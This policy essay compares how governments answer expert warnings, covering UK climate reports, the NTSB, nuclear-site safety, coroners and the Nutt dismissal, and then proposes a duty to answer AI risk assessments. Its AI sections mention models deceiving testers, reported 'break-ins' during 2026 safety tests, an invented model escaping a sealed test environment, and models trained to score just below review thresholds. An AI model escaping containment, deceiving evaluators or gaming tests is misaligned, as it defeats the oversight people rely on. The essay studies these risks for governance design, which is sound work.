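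Conservative and Labour governments gave the Climate Change Committee nearly the same evasive answer to one recommendation. The committee wants ministers to count international flights and shipping in the UK's carbon budgets, which are its legal limits on emissions. In March 2023 a Conservative government promised to legislate "at the earliest opportunity, subject to Parliamentary scheduling". In October 2025 a Labour government promised to do it "at a convenient opportunity, subject to parliamentary scheduling" (UK Government, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee*, 2025). The parties disagreed about much of climate policy by then, so ideology is a poor explanation for the delay. Both governments said they were already planning as if they had made the change, so it was probably never urgent.

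Vague answers are not always evasive. The committee's top recommendation in 2025 was to make electricity cheaper, and ministers replied in October that they would set out their plans "in due course". Four weeks later the chancellor's budget moved some of the cost of green policies from electricity bills to general taxation. Ministers don't announce tax changes before a budget, so they probably couldn't have given a fuller answer. But nobody could have told from the reply whether they intended to act. Ministers used the same phrase about the committee's advice on the carbon budget for 2038 to 2042, but added a date, June 2026. Parliament had passed that budget by 2 June, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

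Counting accepted recommendations can also mislead. edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* reports that in 2023 the government said it was "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the committee's priority recommendations, mainly through commitments it had already made. The committee had found credible plans for only 25% of the emissions cuts the law required. Both figures can be right, because a government can act partly on 85 recommendations out of 100 and neglect the 15 that would cut emissions most.

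In the same reply, ministers plainly rejected measures that would force families to make "costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles" (Holder, in *'We have to be realistic'*). This is an argument about the cost of acting, so it is not filtering, and opponents can dispute it openly.

The Act works best where the committee gives ministers a number. The committee recommends a level for each carbon budget, and a minister who wants a different level must publish the reasons. Governments led by each of the main parties have adopted the recommended level every time.

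### What the High Court enforced

Campaigners have twice persuaded the High Court that the government's climate plans were unlawful. Both rulings depended on what ministers knew when they approved the plans.

In July 2022 Justice David Holgate ruled against the Net Zero Strategy, which the government had published the previous October. Officials had calculated that the policies they could put numbers on would deliver 95% of the cuts needed for the 2033 to 2037 carbon budget. But they had not told the minister who approved the strategy how much each policy would contribute, or how the government would make up the other 5%. The published strategy did not mention the gap. Holgate ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

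Ministers produced a new plan, and in May 2024 Justice Clive Sheldon ruled that it was unlawful too. The energy secretary had approved it on the assumption that every policy would deliver in full. His officials' papers neither justified that assumption nor showed him which policies were likely to fall short. That assumption is important in a plan with no slack. If ten policies add up to exactly the cut required and each has an independent 90% chance of working, they will deliver 90% of the cut on average, and the chance that all ten will work is 35%.

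The court was enforcing section 13 of the Act, which obliges ministers to prepare policies that they consider will meet the carbon budgets, and section 14, which obliges them to report those policies to Parliament. Neither ruling was about section 37, the duty to answer the committee. A judge can establish from the files what a minister was told about a plan, but would find it much harder to decide whether a vague paragraph counts as a response to "the points raised". A minister can also move the deadline before anyone sues over it.

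In both cases, a forecast reached a minister without its uncertainty, which is one of the five ways an institution can lose a forecast. Nothing suggests that the officials meant to mislead anyone. The remedy worked without proof of motive because the judges only had to find that the minister lacked information the law required. But the rulings did not oblige ministers to choose good policies, and the report written to comply with the first ruling failed in the second case.

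The rulings probably did more than section 37 to get ministers to reply to the committee. Ministers published their overdue reply to the 2022 report as an annex to the new plan on 30 March 2023, a day before the court's deadline. In October 2025 they again published their reply on the same day as a court-ordered plan.

### Crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It "can only make recommendations", according to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

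Since 1975 the U.S. transportation secretary has had to answer each recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board sends him. The U.S. Code requires him to say whether he will adopt all, part or none of it, and to give a timetable for anything he adopts and detailed reasons for anything he refuses. The board publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database. The secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline safety recommendations that he has refused or not yet finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadlines.

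This makes an evasive answer harder to write than in Britain, because "we will consider this in due course" is not one of the three options. The board keeps a recommendation open until it has an answer it can judge. A long list of open recommendations is embarrassing, so a department has reason to boast about a short one. In 2012 the transportation secretary announced how many recommendations the department had completed (Department of Transportation, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010*, 2012).

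The board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count the recipients have adopted roughly four in five. That is a high share for a body with no power to compel anyone, but some adoptions were very slow:

- In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 off Long Island and killed 230 people. That December the board recommended measures to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration made its final rule in 2008, after its engineers had found a much cheaper way of doing it.
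- In 1970, after two trains collided in Connecticut, the board recommended systems that stop a train automatically when its driver makes a mistake. Congress made them compulsory in October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing them in December 2020.

The 90-day limit therefore applies to the reply and has little effect on when anybody acts. In both cases cost seems to have caused much of the delay, and nobody doubted that fuel vapour explodes.

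### Nuclear weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the energy secretary on safety at the sites where the United States makes and stores nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 1988 and gave it the strictest of the four procedures, set out in the U.S. Code (2023):

1. The board sends the secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final version. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees, to accept or reject it in whole or part. He must publish the reply, and the public can comment on it.
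3. If he rejects any of it, the board must either repeat the recommendation or revise it. He then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish his reasoning and send it to committees in both houses of Congress.
4. He must produce a plan for whatever he accepts within 90 days and complete it within a year, or explain the delay to Congress.

For an imminent or severe threat, the board writes to the president, who decides. If the secretary accepts a recommendation at once and nobody asks for an extension, the law allows 500 days (45 + 90 + 365) from publication to finish the work.

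Unusually, an American energy secretary who rejects the nuclear board's advice must consider the board's reply and decide again. A British minister who rejects the climate committee's advice need take no further step for a year. The Department of Energy went through the American process with a 2020 recommendation on its nuclear safety rules, and the secretary sent Congress her final decision and reasons (Department of Energy, 2021).

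The energy secretary can still dispute whether the procedure applies. In 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board recommended that the Department of Energy prepare better for a leak of tritium, a radioactive gas, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Leone (2020) reports in *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* that the board feared the department had rejected the recommendation because most of the people such a leak would harm work for the department or its contractors, and that the department avoided settling the legal question in its report to Congress. The procedure also exempts classified information from publication, so outsiders can't check every exchange.

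### Coroners

Coroners investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, and the coroner thinks somebody should act, the coroner must report the risk to a person or organisation with the power to act. Since July 2008, recipients have had to reply within 56 days, according to the UK Government's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses*.

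Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, *Chapter 16*, coroners must identify the concern and leave the remedy to the recipient. This might reduce solution aversion, because a hospital can read about a danger without also being given a remedy it dislikes. However, nobody seems to have compared replies to reports with and without a remedy.

The same guidance lets a coroner consider whether a report has any realistic prospect of being acted on, including whether the recipient could afford to act. This avoids pointless reports, but it could also stop a warning from reaching the people most reluctant to hear it.

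After sending a report, the coroner has no power to chase a missing reply or ask for a better one. Durran (2025) writes in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor* that "Coroners are judges, not regulators." Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, up from 569 the year before.

Estimates of how many coroners' reports go unanswered vary. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found no reply to 1,495 reports, or 28% of the total, and only partial replies to another 14%, according to Patient Safety Learning. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* found that NHS bodies had answered 51% of the reports sent to them about blood-thinning drugs. Government bodies had answered 29%, though they received only 17 reports.

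The official count is much lower. Since December 2024 the Chief Coroner has published the names of organisations that miss the deadline, after checking with coroners' offices. The first list covered 25 reports, under 5% of the year's total. The researchers' figures go back to 2013 and may include replies that existed but never reached the public website, which would explain some of the gap. Public naming may explain more of it. These are the counts from the Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026):

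| Replies due | Reports still unanswered | Of which sent to the Ministry of Justice or its prison service |
|---|---|---|
| January to mid-December 2024 | 25 | 10 |
| Mid-December 2024 to mid-June 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| Mid-June to mid-December 2025 | 9 | 0 |
| Mid-December 2025 to mid-June 2026 | 3 | 0 |

The first list covers nearly a year and the others about six months each, so the rate fell from about 13 per half-year to 3. The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for policy on coroners, had the most missing replies until the Chief Coroner named it, and it has not appeared on a list since. The Chief Coroner also sent coroners an updated list of government contacts, so some reports may have gone unanswered because they were sent to the wrong address.

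Some organisations don't mind being named. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) found two replies that were two years overdue.

Naming an organisation gets it to reply but does not ensure that the reply is good. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* describes a study by Baker and colleagues of 210 replies to reports about mental health deaths between 2010 and 2020. They found replies that were generic and did not address the coroner's concerns, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or blamed somebody else. These organisations had no ideological reason to doubt the danger, but they had reputations to protect. An official who must give reasons may also simply defend a position, as the experienced Danish councillors did.

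In April 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued the *Regulation 29 Response Template*, an optional template intended to make replies address each concern directly.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

A duty to consult an expert body is weaker than a duty to answer it. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 obliges British ministers to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal class, which determines how heavy the penalties are. It does not oblige them to follow the advice or to explain why they haven't.

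In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in class C. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it to class B, partly because of uncertainty about what stronger strains do to mental health. This was a defensible choice about how much evidence to require for stricter control. In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy from class A to class B, and she refused.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who by then chaired the council, had just published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. By his estimate, riding causes serious harm about once in every 350 outings and ecstasy about once in every 10,000 uses, which would make riding nearly 30 times as dangerous. Smith told Parliament that the comparison trivialised the dangers of drugs. She was objecting to how the public might take the figures, and she did not offer better ones.

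In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

Johnson said he dismissed Nutt because Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. This reason has some merit, since ministers need to be able to talk frankly with advisers, and the class of a drug depends partly on values that science can't settle. But Nutt's ranking assessed harm, which was the council's subject. Johnson's principle would also require him to dismiss an adviser who publicly demanded tougher drug laws, but no such case arose to show whether he would.

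Ministers broke no law, because the Act required them only to consult the council, which they had done, and did not protect the chairman from dismissal. In 2010 the government published principles stating that scientific advisers may speak freely and that ministers should explain publicly why they reject advice. The next year, Parliament removed the requirement that the council include people with experience in medicine, chemistry and other named fields.

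Conservative ministers later banned khat, a mild stimulant, and tightened the law on nitrous oxide, both against the council's advice. In all four disagreements, under two parties, ministers were stricter than their advisers. This looks more like the result of a shared fear of seeming soft on drugs than of either party's ideology. If that fear affected what ministers believed about the drugs as well as what they did, this is also a case of filtering towards alarm.

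### Weakening the adviser or repealing the law

An official who doesn't want to answer an expert body can weaken the body without changing the law that requires an answer. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs three members for a quorum, according to its *Enabling Legislation* (2016). It fell below three in 2025, and without a quorum it can't vote on recommendations that the government would have to answer.

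In 2017 the board's own chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish it, which he considered a relic of the Cold War. The board made no formal recommendations in 2016, 2017 or 2018. In 2018 the Energy Department restricted the board's access to information, staff and sites. Congress responded in 2019 by rewriting the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access". The procedure survived because legislators from both parties wanted to keep it.

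Vacancies are also a problem elsewhere. Britain's climate committee had only an interim chairman for about two years after June 2023. In the United States, Donald Trump removed the vice-chairman of the NTSB, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

A legislature can also repeal the duty. Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. She said that climate change was real but that the Act had loaded the country with costs and done nothing to cut global emissions.

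Her argument was about the cost and usefulness of the remedy, so it does not show solution aversion. But repealing the Act would remove the committee, its reports and the government's duty to answer them, as well as the targets. The government would then receive fewer forecasts that it might dispute. A party that objected only to the targets could repeal those and keep the reports, then use them to judge whether the change had mattered.

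The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the political consensus on climate "has broken down". It blamed rises in gas prices and the cost of living, which it thinks voters wrongly attributed to climate policy. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so this is partly one side's account of the dispute.

### The duty or the subject

The NTSB's success may owe more to its subject than to its legal powers. Hardly anyone's politics depend on whether a fuel tank can explode. The board investigates after a crash, so the danger is no longer a forecast, and its remedies are usually technical. Four cases, sorted by duty and subject, give some idea of which matters more:

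| | A legal duty to reply | No legal duty to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Less divisive subject | Coroners' reports: many replies missing or generic until the naming began, and fewer missing since | NTSB recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and states: most adopted |
| More divisive subject | UK climate reports: replies come, often late and vague | Drugs council: ministers overruled it and dismissed its chairman |

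The National Transportation Safety Board's record is evidence against the idea that a legal duty to respond explains why recipients adopt expert recommendations. The law obliges only the transportation secretary to answer the board, but the overall adoption rate of about 80% also covers recommendations to companies and state governments, which have no such duty. They may comply because of reputation, insurance and the fear of lawsuits. The coroners' reports are evidence against the idea that an uncontroversial subject explains it. Everyone wants to prevent deaths in hospitals and prisons, yet a quarter or more of the reports seem to have gone unanswered until somebody published the names of those who had not replied.

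Britain's Climate Change Committee also reports every two years on adaptation, meaning how well the country is preparing for floods, heatwaves and other effects of climate change. The duty to respond in section 37 covers these reports too. Ministers answered the emissions and adaptation reports on the same day in 2019 (Hansard, 2019) and again in October 2025 (UK Government, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report*, 2025). Adaptation is much less divisive than cutting emissions, because almost no party campaigns against flood defences. Yet the committee has repeatedly found the government's progress on adaptation inadequate, while emissions have roughly halved since 1990. This suggests that political division is not the main obstacle to progress.

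Another difference is that emissions have legally binding budgets with dates, which campaigners can go to court over, while adaptation has no equivalent. Cheap wind power and the end of coal also helped to cut emissions, so the law was not the only cause. But the comparison suggests that a reply does little unless the law also sets ministers a measurable target.

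## Designs for getting AI risk assessments answered

Since 2024, several governments have required AI companies to report dangers to them. None of the main AI laws requires a government to reply publicly, by a set date, to such a report or to a warning from its own scientists. Three bills before the US Congress would give officials more power to block dangerous models than existing US law does, but officials with that power could still ignore a warning.

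| Law, bill or agreement | Who warns | Who receives the warning | Must the recipient answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A panel of independent scientists | European Commission | No. It may investigate, and the Act sets no deadline |
| California's SB 53 | AI companies | The state's emergency office | No. It publishes an anonymised yearly summary |
| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists | All member states | No |
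| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Department | It could block a model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Private verifiers | Commerce Department | It would have to approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | He could block a model |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements | METR and other evaluators | The company and the public | No |

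### Laws in force

In the European Union, the scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the AI Act's strictest rules. The panel has to set out its facts and reasons. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to respond by demanding documents, testing the model itself and, if necessary, requiring the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

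The Commission can also do nothing, and the Act does not oblige it to publish the alert or explain its inaction. It has to inform a board of the member states only if it is about to use its powers, so an ignored alert may leave no record outside the Commission and the panel.

The word "concrete" could cause trouble too. If scientists forecast a loss of control in three years, the Commission could reply that nothing concrete has happened yet. A determined panel could avoid this objection by issuing an alert about how powerful the model is, which needs no prediction of harm.

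California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for these larger developers.

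The office must review the incident reports and, from 2027, publish a yearly summary that names nobody, but it does not have to state what it did about any report.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as California's answer to a dilemma. Acting early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed, so the state decided to collect evidence first. The Carnegie group thinks the state still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and the law's definitions suggest why. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during safety tests and apparently injured nobody, so the companies may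 have had no duty to report them.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on similar lines, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, over American opposition. They write a yearly summary of research for a conference of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their mandate excludes military AI and bars them from prescribing policies. A minister can attend the conference and praise the summary without acting on it. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings awkward to disown later but also lets governments weaken the wording.

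### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills with the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again.

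The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this approach, arguing that the government can't simply pay its own centre to run the necessary tests because they do not exist yet. In the June 2026 draft that preceded the bill, verifiers would have reported to the centre at least twice a year. If one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it. This would protect against filtering, because a state attorney general from the other party could still act on a warning that federal officials disliked, provided he saw it. But the same draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

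Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version gave developers 72 hours to report incidents and required Congress's auditor, the GAO, to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The yearly check matters because a verifier that depends on developers for its income is in much the same position as Prendergast's employee. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

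Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In September he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill would stop developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, so officials would have to make a decision. American administrative law requires agencies to give brief grounds when they refuse an application, but not when they approve one. Unless the bill requires reasons for approvals, an official who approved a model despite a verifier's warning might have less to explain than one who refused it.

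Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act the day before. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. The Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, including internal use. The testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

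If the president signed the bill on 1 February 2027, the emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in August 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers before then. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress, so to them 18 months would look like a sensible time to write good rules.

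Hashim and colleagues describe powers to test and block in all three bills, but no duty on officials to publish their reasons for not using those powers. Jacobs's announcement doesn't mention such a duty either. If the commerce secretary doubted a warning because he disliked the only available remedy, he could let the model through without publicly explaining why.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. Anthropic has warned about AI more loudly than most, so sincere worry about a danger does not guarantee support for strong rules.

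### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now see more of the leading companies' work than most governments do. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its post *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

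OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. According to its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In both arrangements, the assessed company decides what to redact, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction is justified or merely convenient for the company. METR's complaint about Anthropic's redactions shows how much this can matter.

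METR also differs from bank examiners in what happens after it finds a problem. Bank examiners work for a regulator, which can demand a written plan from the bank's board and issue orders if the plan is poor. METR works for nobody with that power, so it can publish its findings but the company can decide whether to reply. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That will produce more assessments, but the companies' September accord with Trump sends the auditors' reports to the companies' own boards.

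### A duty to respond, part by part

Existing duties in other fields suggest what a stronger design for AI could contain. This version has eight parts:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A warning or reassurance that would change policy under the government's own published threshold, or an event the government has named in advance |
| Author | A panel of 12 scientists chosen by several parties, any four of whom can issue an assessment |
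| Addressee | One named minister, together with the government's chief scientist |
| Deadline | 45 days, or 7 if the panel considers the danger imminent |
| Contents | The government's probability, its decision threshold, the evidence that would change its mind, and its plan |
| Secret annex | Technical details only, with a judge to settle disputes |
| Sanction | A court order to reply and, for imminent dangers, a temporary hold on the model |
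| Protection against closure | Fixed terms, funding for several years, and a stand-in body |

The trigger depends on the government publishing a threshold for each major danger, which a new government could do in its first six months. Until it did, a default of 1% would apply. A government with a published threshold of 10% would not have to reply to an estimate of 3%, because the estimate would change nothing. To guard against excessive caution, the minister would also have to justify keeping a costly restriction if the panel's estimate fell below the threshold.

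A minister could avoid answering most warnings by announcing a threshold of 90%, but she would have to defend that figure in public, and it would expire when the government changed.

Letting four of the 12 scientists issue an assessment would prevent a majority from blocking it. The other eight would publish their own estimates alongside it, so readers could see whether most of the panel or only a minority supported the warning. The panel would also need the right to read evaluators' findings without the companies' redactions, because METR's best evidence is otherwise unavailable to anyone who could use it in a warning.

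The chief scientist would sign the probability and the minister would sign the threshold, because the minister has a democratic mandate to decide how much risk to accept, but not how likely an event is. The scientist would file the probability with the panel before discussing it with the minister. Otherwise it might move towards the minister's opinion, as in Prendergast's theory of yes-men.

The deadline matters more for AI than for climate policy. CAISI thought open Chinese models lagged by four months at hacking, and British ministers have recently taken longer than that, on average, to reply to their climate advisers. At that speed, a dangerous ability could spread to a model anyone can download before the government replied. A 45-day limit would use up a little over a third of the four months. Only the panel should be able to extend it, because a limit that ministers could extend themselves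 would not really bind them.

Courts could enforce this duty more easily than Britain's, because a judge can check whether a reply contains a probability and a threshold without deciding whether either is wise. Naming late departments worked well with coroners' reports, so the panel should also publish a list of overdue replies. If the danger is imminent, a missed deadline would automatically put a 30-day hold on the model. The minister could lift the hold the same day by replying.

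Protection against closure is the hardest part to write, and it got little thought in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, a single line in the definitions section created the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the official who would run the whole system. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, and a secretary who disliked warnings could choose someone unlikely to send any.

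Fixed terms may not be enough in the United States, because Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have limited Congress's power to protect executive officials from dismissal. A backup would help if the panel lost its quorum, as the nuclear safety board did in 2025. The panel's power to issue warnings could then pass to the GAO, whose head serves for 15 years and answers to Congress.

### An invented warning

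Suppose on 1 March a panel of this kind reports on a new model that escaped from a sealed test environment in 6 of 200 attempts. Nine of the 12 scientists estimate a 5% chance that a model this capable will escape its developer's control and cause $300 billion of damage within two years. They suggest a compulsory security review of all such models. It would cost $6 billion over the two years and halve the chance of the disaster.

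The review would prevent half of a $300 billion loss, so the break-even probability is 6 ÷ 150, or 4%. The government has already published that threshold. The panel's 5% is above it, and the minister must reply by 15 April. She could send any of these replies:

| Reply | Probability | Threshold | What would change the government's mind | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | An escape from the stronger containment that companies actually use | No review |
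| B | 5% | 12% | A similar review in China | No review |
| C | 5% | 4% | A year of tests without an escape | Review |
| D | 5% | 4% | Nothing stated | No review |
| E | "We take this seriously" | None | None | To follow in due course |

Reply A is a factual dispute. The chief scientist thinks the test environment was weaker than real ones, and anyone with access to the model can check this by repeating the test in a better one. Suppose the panel does so and the model escapes again. If the chief scientist thinks such an escape is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, the odds that it is real should rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of 4.8%. That is above the government's own threshold, so it should order the review.

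In Reply B, the minister accepts the 5% but disputes the cost. She adds $12 billion for ground that American companies might lose to Chinese ones, which raises the cost to $18 billion and the threshold to 18 ÷ 150, or 12%. Her opponents can then argue about the $12 billion. If China adopted a similar review, most of that cost would disappear and she would have little reason to refuse.

Reply D contradicts itself, since the government's own figures support the review. Reply E does not count as a reply, so a court could order a proper one.

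A single reply cannot prove filtering, since a minister who sent reply A might really have a sceptical chief scientist. But the figures would allow comparisons that are impossible today. If the same government put the chance of the same disaster at 5% when asking for a bigger security budget and 1% when resisting the review, its estimate would depend on the remedy. If it abandoned the 1% after the second escape and immediately raised its threshold to 12%, it would be changing its reasons and keeping its conclusion, as the EPA did with the endangerment repeal. The minister might have a good explanation, such as a new Chinese model in the meantime, but she would have to give it.

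### Other remedies

A government can also agree on its action before the evidence arrives. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This helps because people choose the threshold before they know which side of it they will be on. A company can still be tempted to skew the measurement, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" illustrates, so someone else should do the measuring.

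People can also move thresholds. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts if the federal deficit exceeded yearly targets. Two years later it relaxed the targets, and in 1990 it replaced the system. But Congress had to vote publicly to make these changes, which is harder than ignoring a report.

Forecasting tournaments would give officials a better reason to trust or discount a source than the source's politics. Organisers usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. On events that happen half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25 and one who always says 10% averages 0.41. About 25 independent questions would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

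Rare disasters are much harder to score. On events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, and one who always says 1% gets 0.0491. Telling the two apart would take roughly 475 questions, which is too many when each one concerns a potential catastrophe. Tournaments can therefore show who is good at predicting test scores, release dates and security incidents, but they can't show directly whether reply A or the panel was right about loss of control. A good record on those more ordinary questions is still some evidence of good judgment about loss of control, and it is available within a year or two.

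Opponents can also study a question together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap. But the participants also worked out which near-term events would change their minds, such as evaluators finding that AI systems could copy themselves and gather resources. A government could use these events in the third part of its reply.

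Having several parties choose the advisers makes it harder for a new government to dismiss them as allies of the previous one. Germany's parliamentary commission on AI, which sat from 2018 to 2020, had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts named by the parties. Members who disagreed could add dissenting opinions. The drawback of sharing control among parties is that it can cause deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no party can hold more than three, and most decisions need four votes, so either party can block action. A panel that only publishes assessments can avoid this by letting a minority publish its own. Parties may still choose loyalists over competent scientists, but publishing each member's estimate would at least make that visible.

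### Objections

The duty to reply leaves the decision with the minister, because elected governments are entitled to set their own priorities and a panel of scientists is unelected. The minister could accept the panel's 5% estimate, set the threshold for action at 12% and let voters judge. The panel would gain some power over the agenda, because officials writing replies cannot do other work, but the trigger keeps that power small.

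The more serious problem is that honest answers may hurt ministers politically. A minister who publishes "we think there is a 5% chance of disaster and have decided not to act" makes it easy for opponents to attack her. The easiest way to avoid this is to publish a lower probability, and the duty would then produce the distortion it was meant to reveal. Experienced Danish councillors became more biased when they had to give reasons, and ministers might too. Separate signatures and the panel's published estimates would make it harder to understate the risk, but a minister who appoints the chief scientist can choose a sceptic. Before any country adopts the duty permanently, it would be worth testing whether publicity distorts officials' estimates by having half of them give probabilities in public and half in private.

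Officials could give a range if they object that nobody knows the probability of losing control of AI and that any figure would be invented. If the range is 0.5% to 3% and the threshold for acting is 4%, the uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. If the range is 1% to 20%, the government doesn't know whether acting is worthwhile, and it should tell the public that and explain how it will find out. A government that gives no figure but decides against a $6 billion review has still implicitly put the probability below some level.

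Weak warnings could overwhelm the minister, because this duty would send every warning to one person, whereas coroners send their reports to many organisations. The published threshold would screen out most of them, and the panel could merge repeated warnings about the same danger. A cap of, say, six ordinary warnings a year would make the panel choose the most important, but it should also list the ones it left out.

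Critics will count false alarms, but a single warning that comes to nothing, as with the 1976 flu forecast, need not be a mistake. Suppose the panel gave 40 independent 5% warnings, nobody acted on any of them, and no disaster followed. If the panel's figures were right, the chance of this would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the record would be only modest evidence against the panel. If people had acted to prevent some of the disasters, the record would be even harder to interpret.

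Secrecy is sometimes justified, since publishing an account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could do more harm than a late reply. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. The secret annex could work in a similar way, opening on a set date unless a judge extends the deadline. Members of both parties on a legislative committee could read it in the meantime.

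The probability and the threshold rarely need to be secret. Knowing that a government puts the probability of a danger at 5% doesn't help an attacker cause it. A company that knew exactly which test score triggered a review might train its model to score just below it, which is a reason to classify the test but not the probability at which ministers would act.

Neither a company nor a minister should decide what goes into the annex, because either may call an embarrassing passage dangerous. SB 53 already requires companies to describe and justify their redactions and to keep the full text for five years. A judge or inspector with a security clearance could read both versions and restore anything that should not have been removed.
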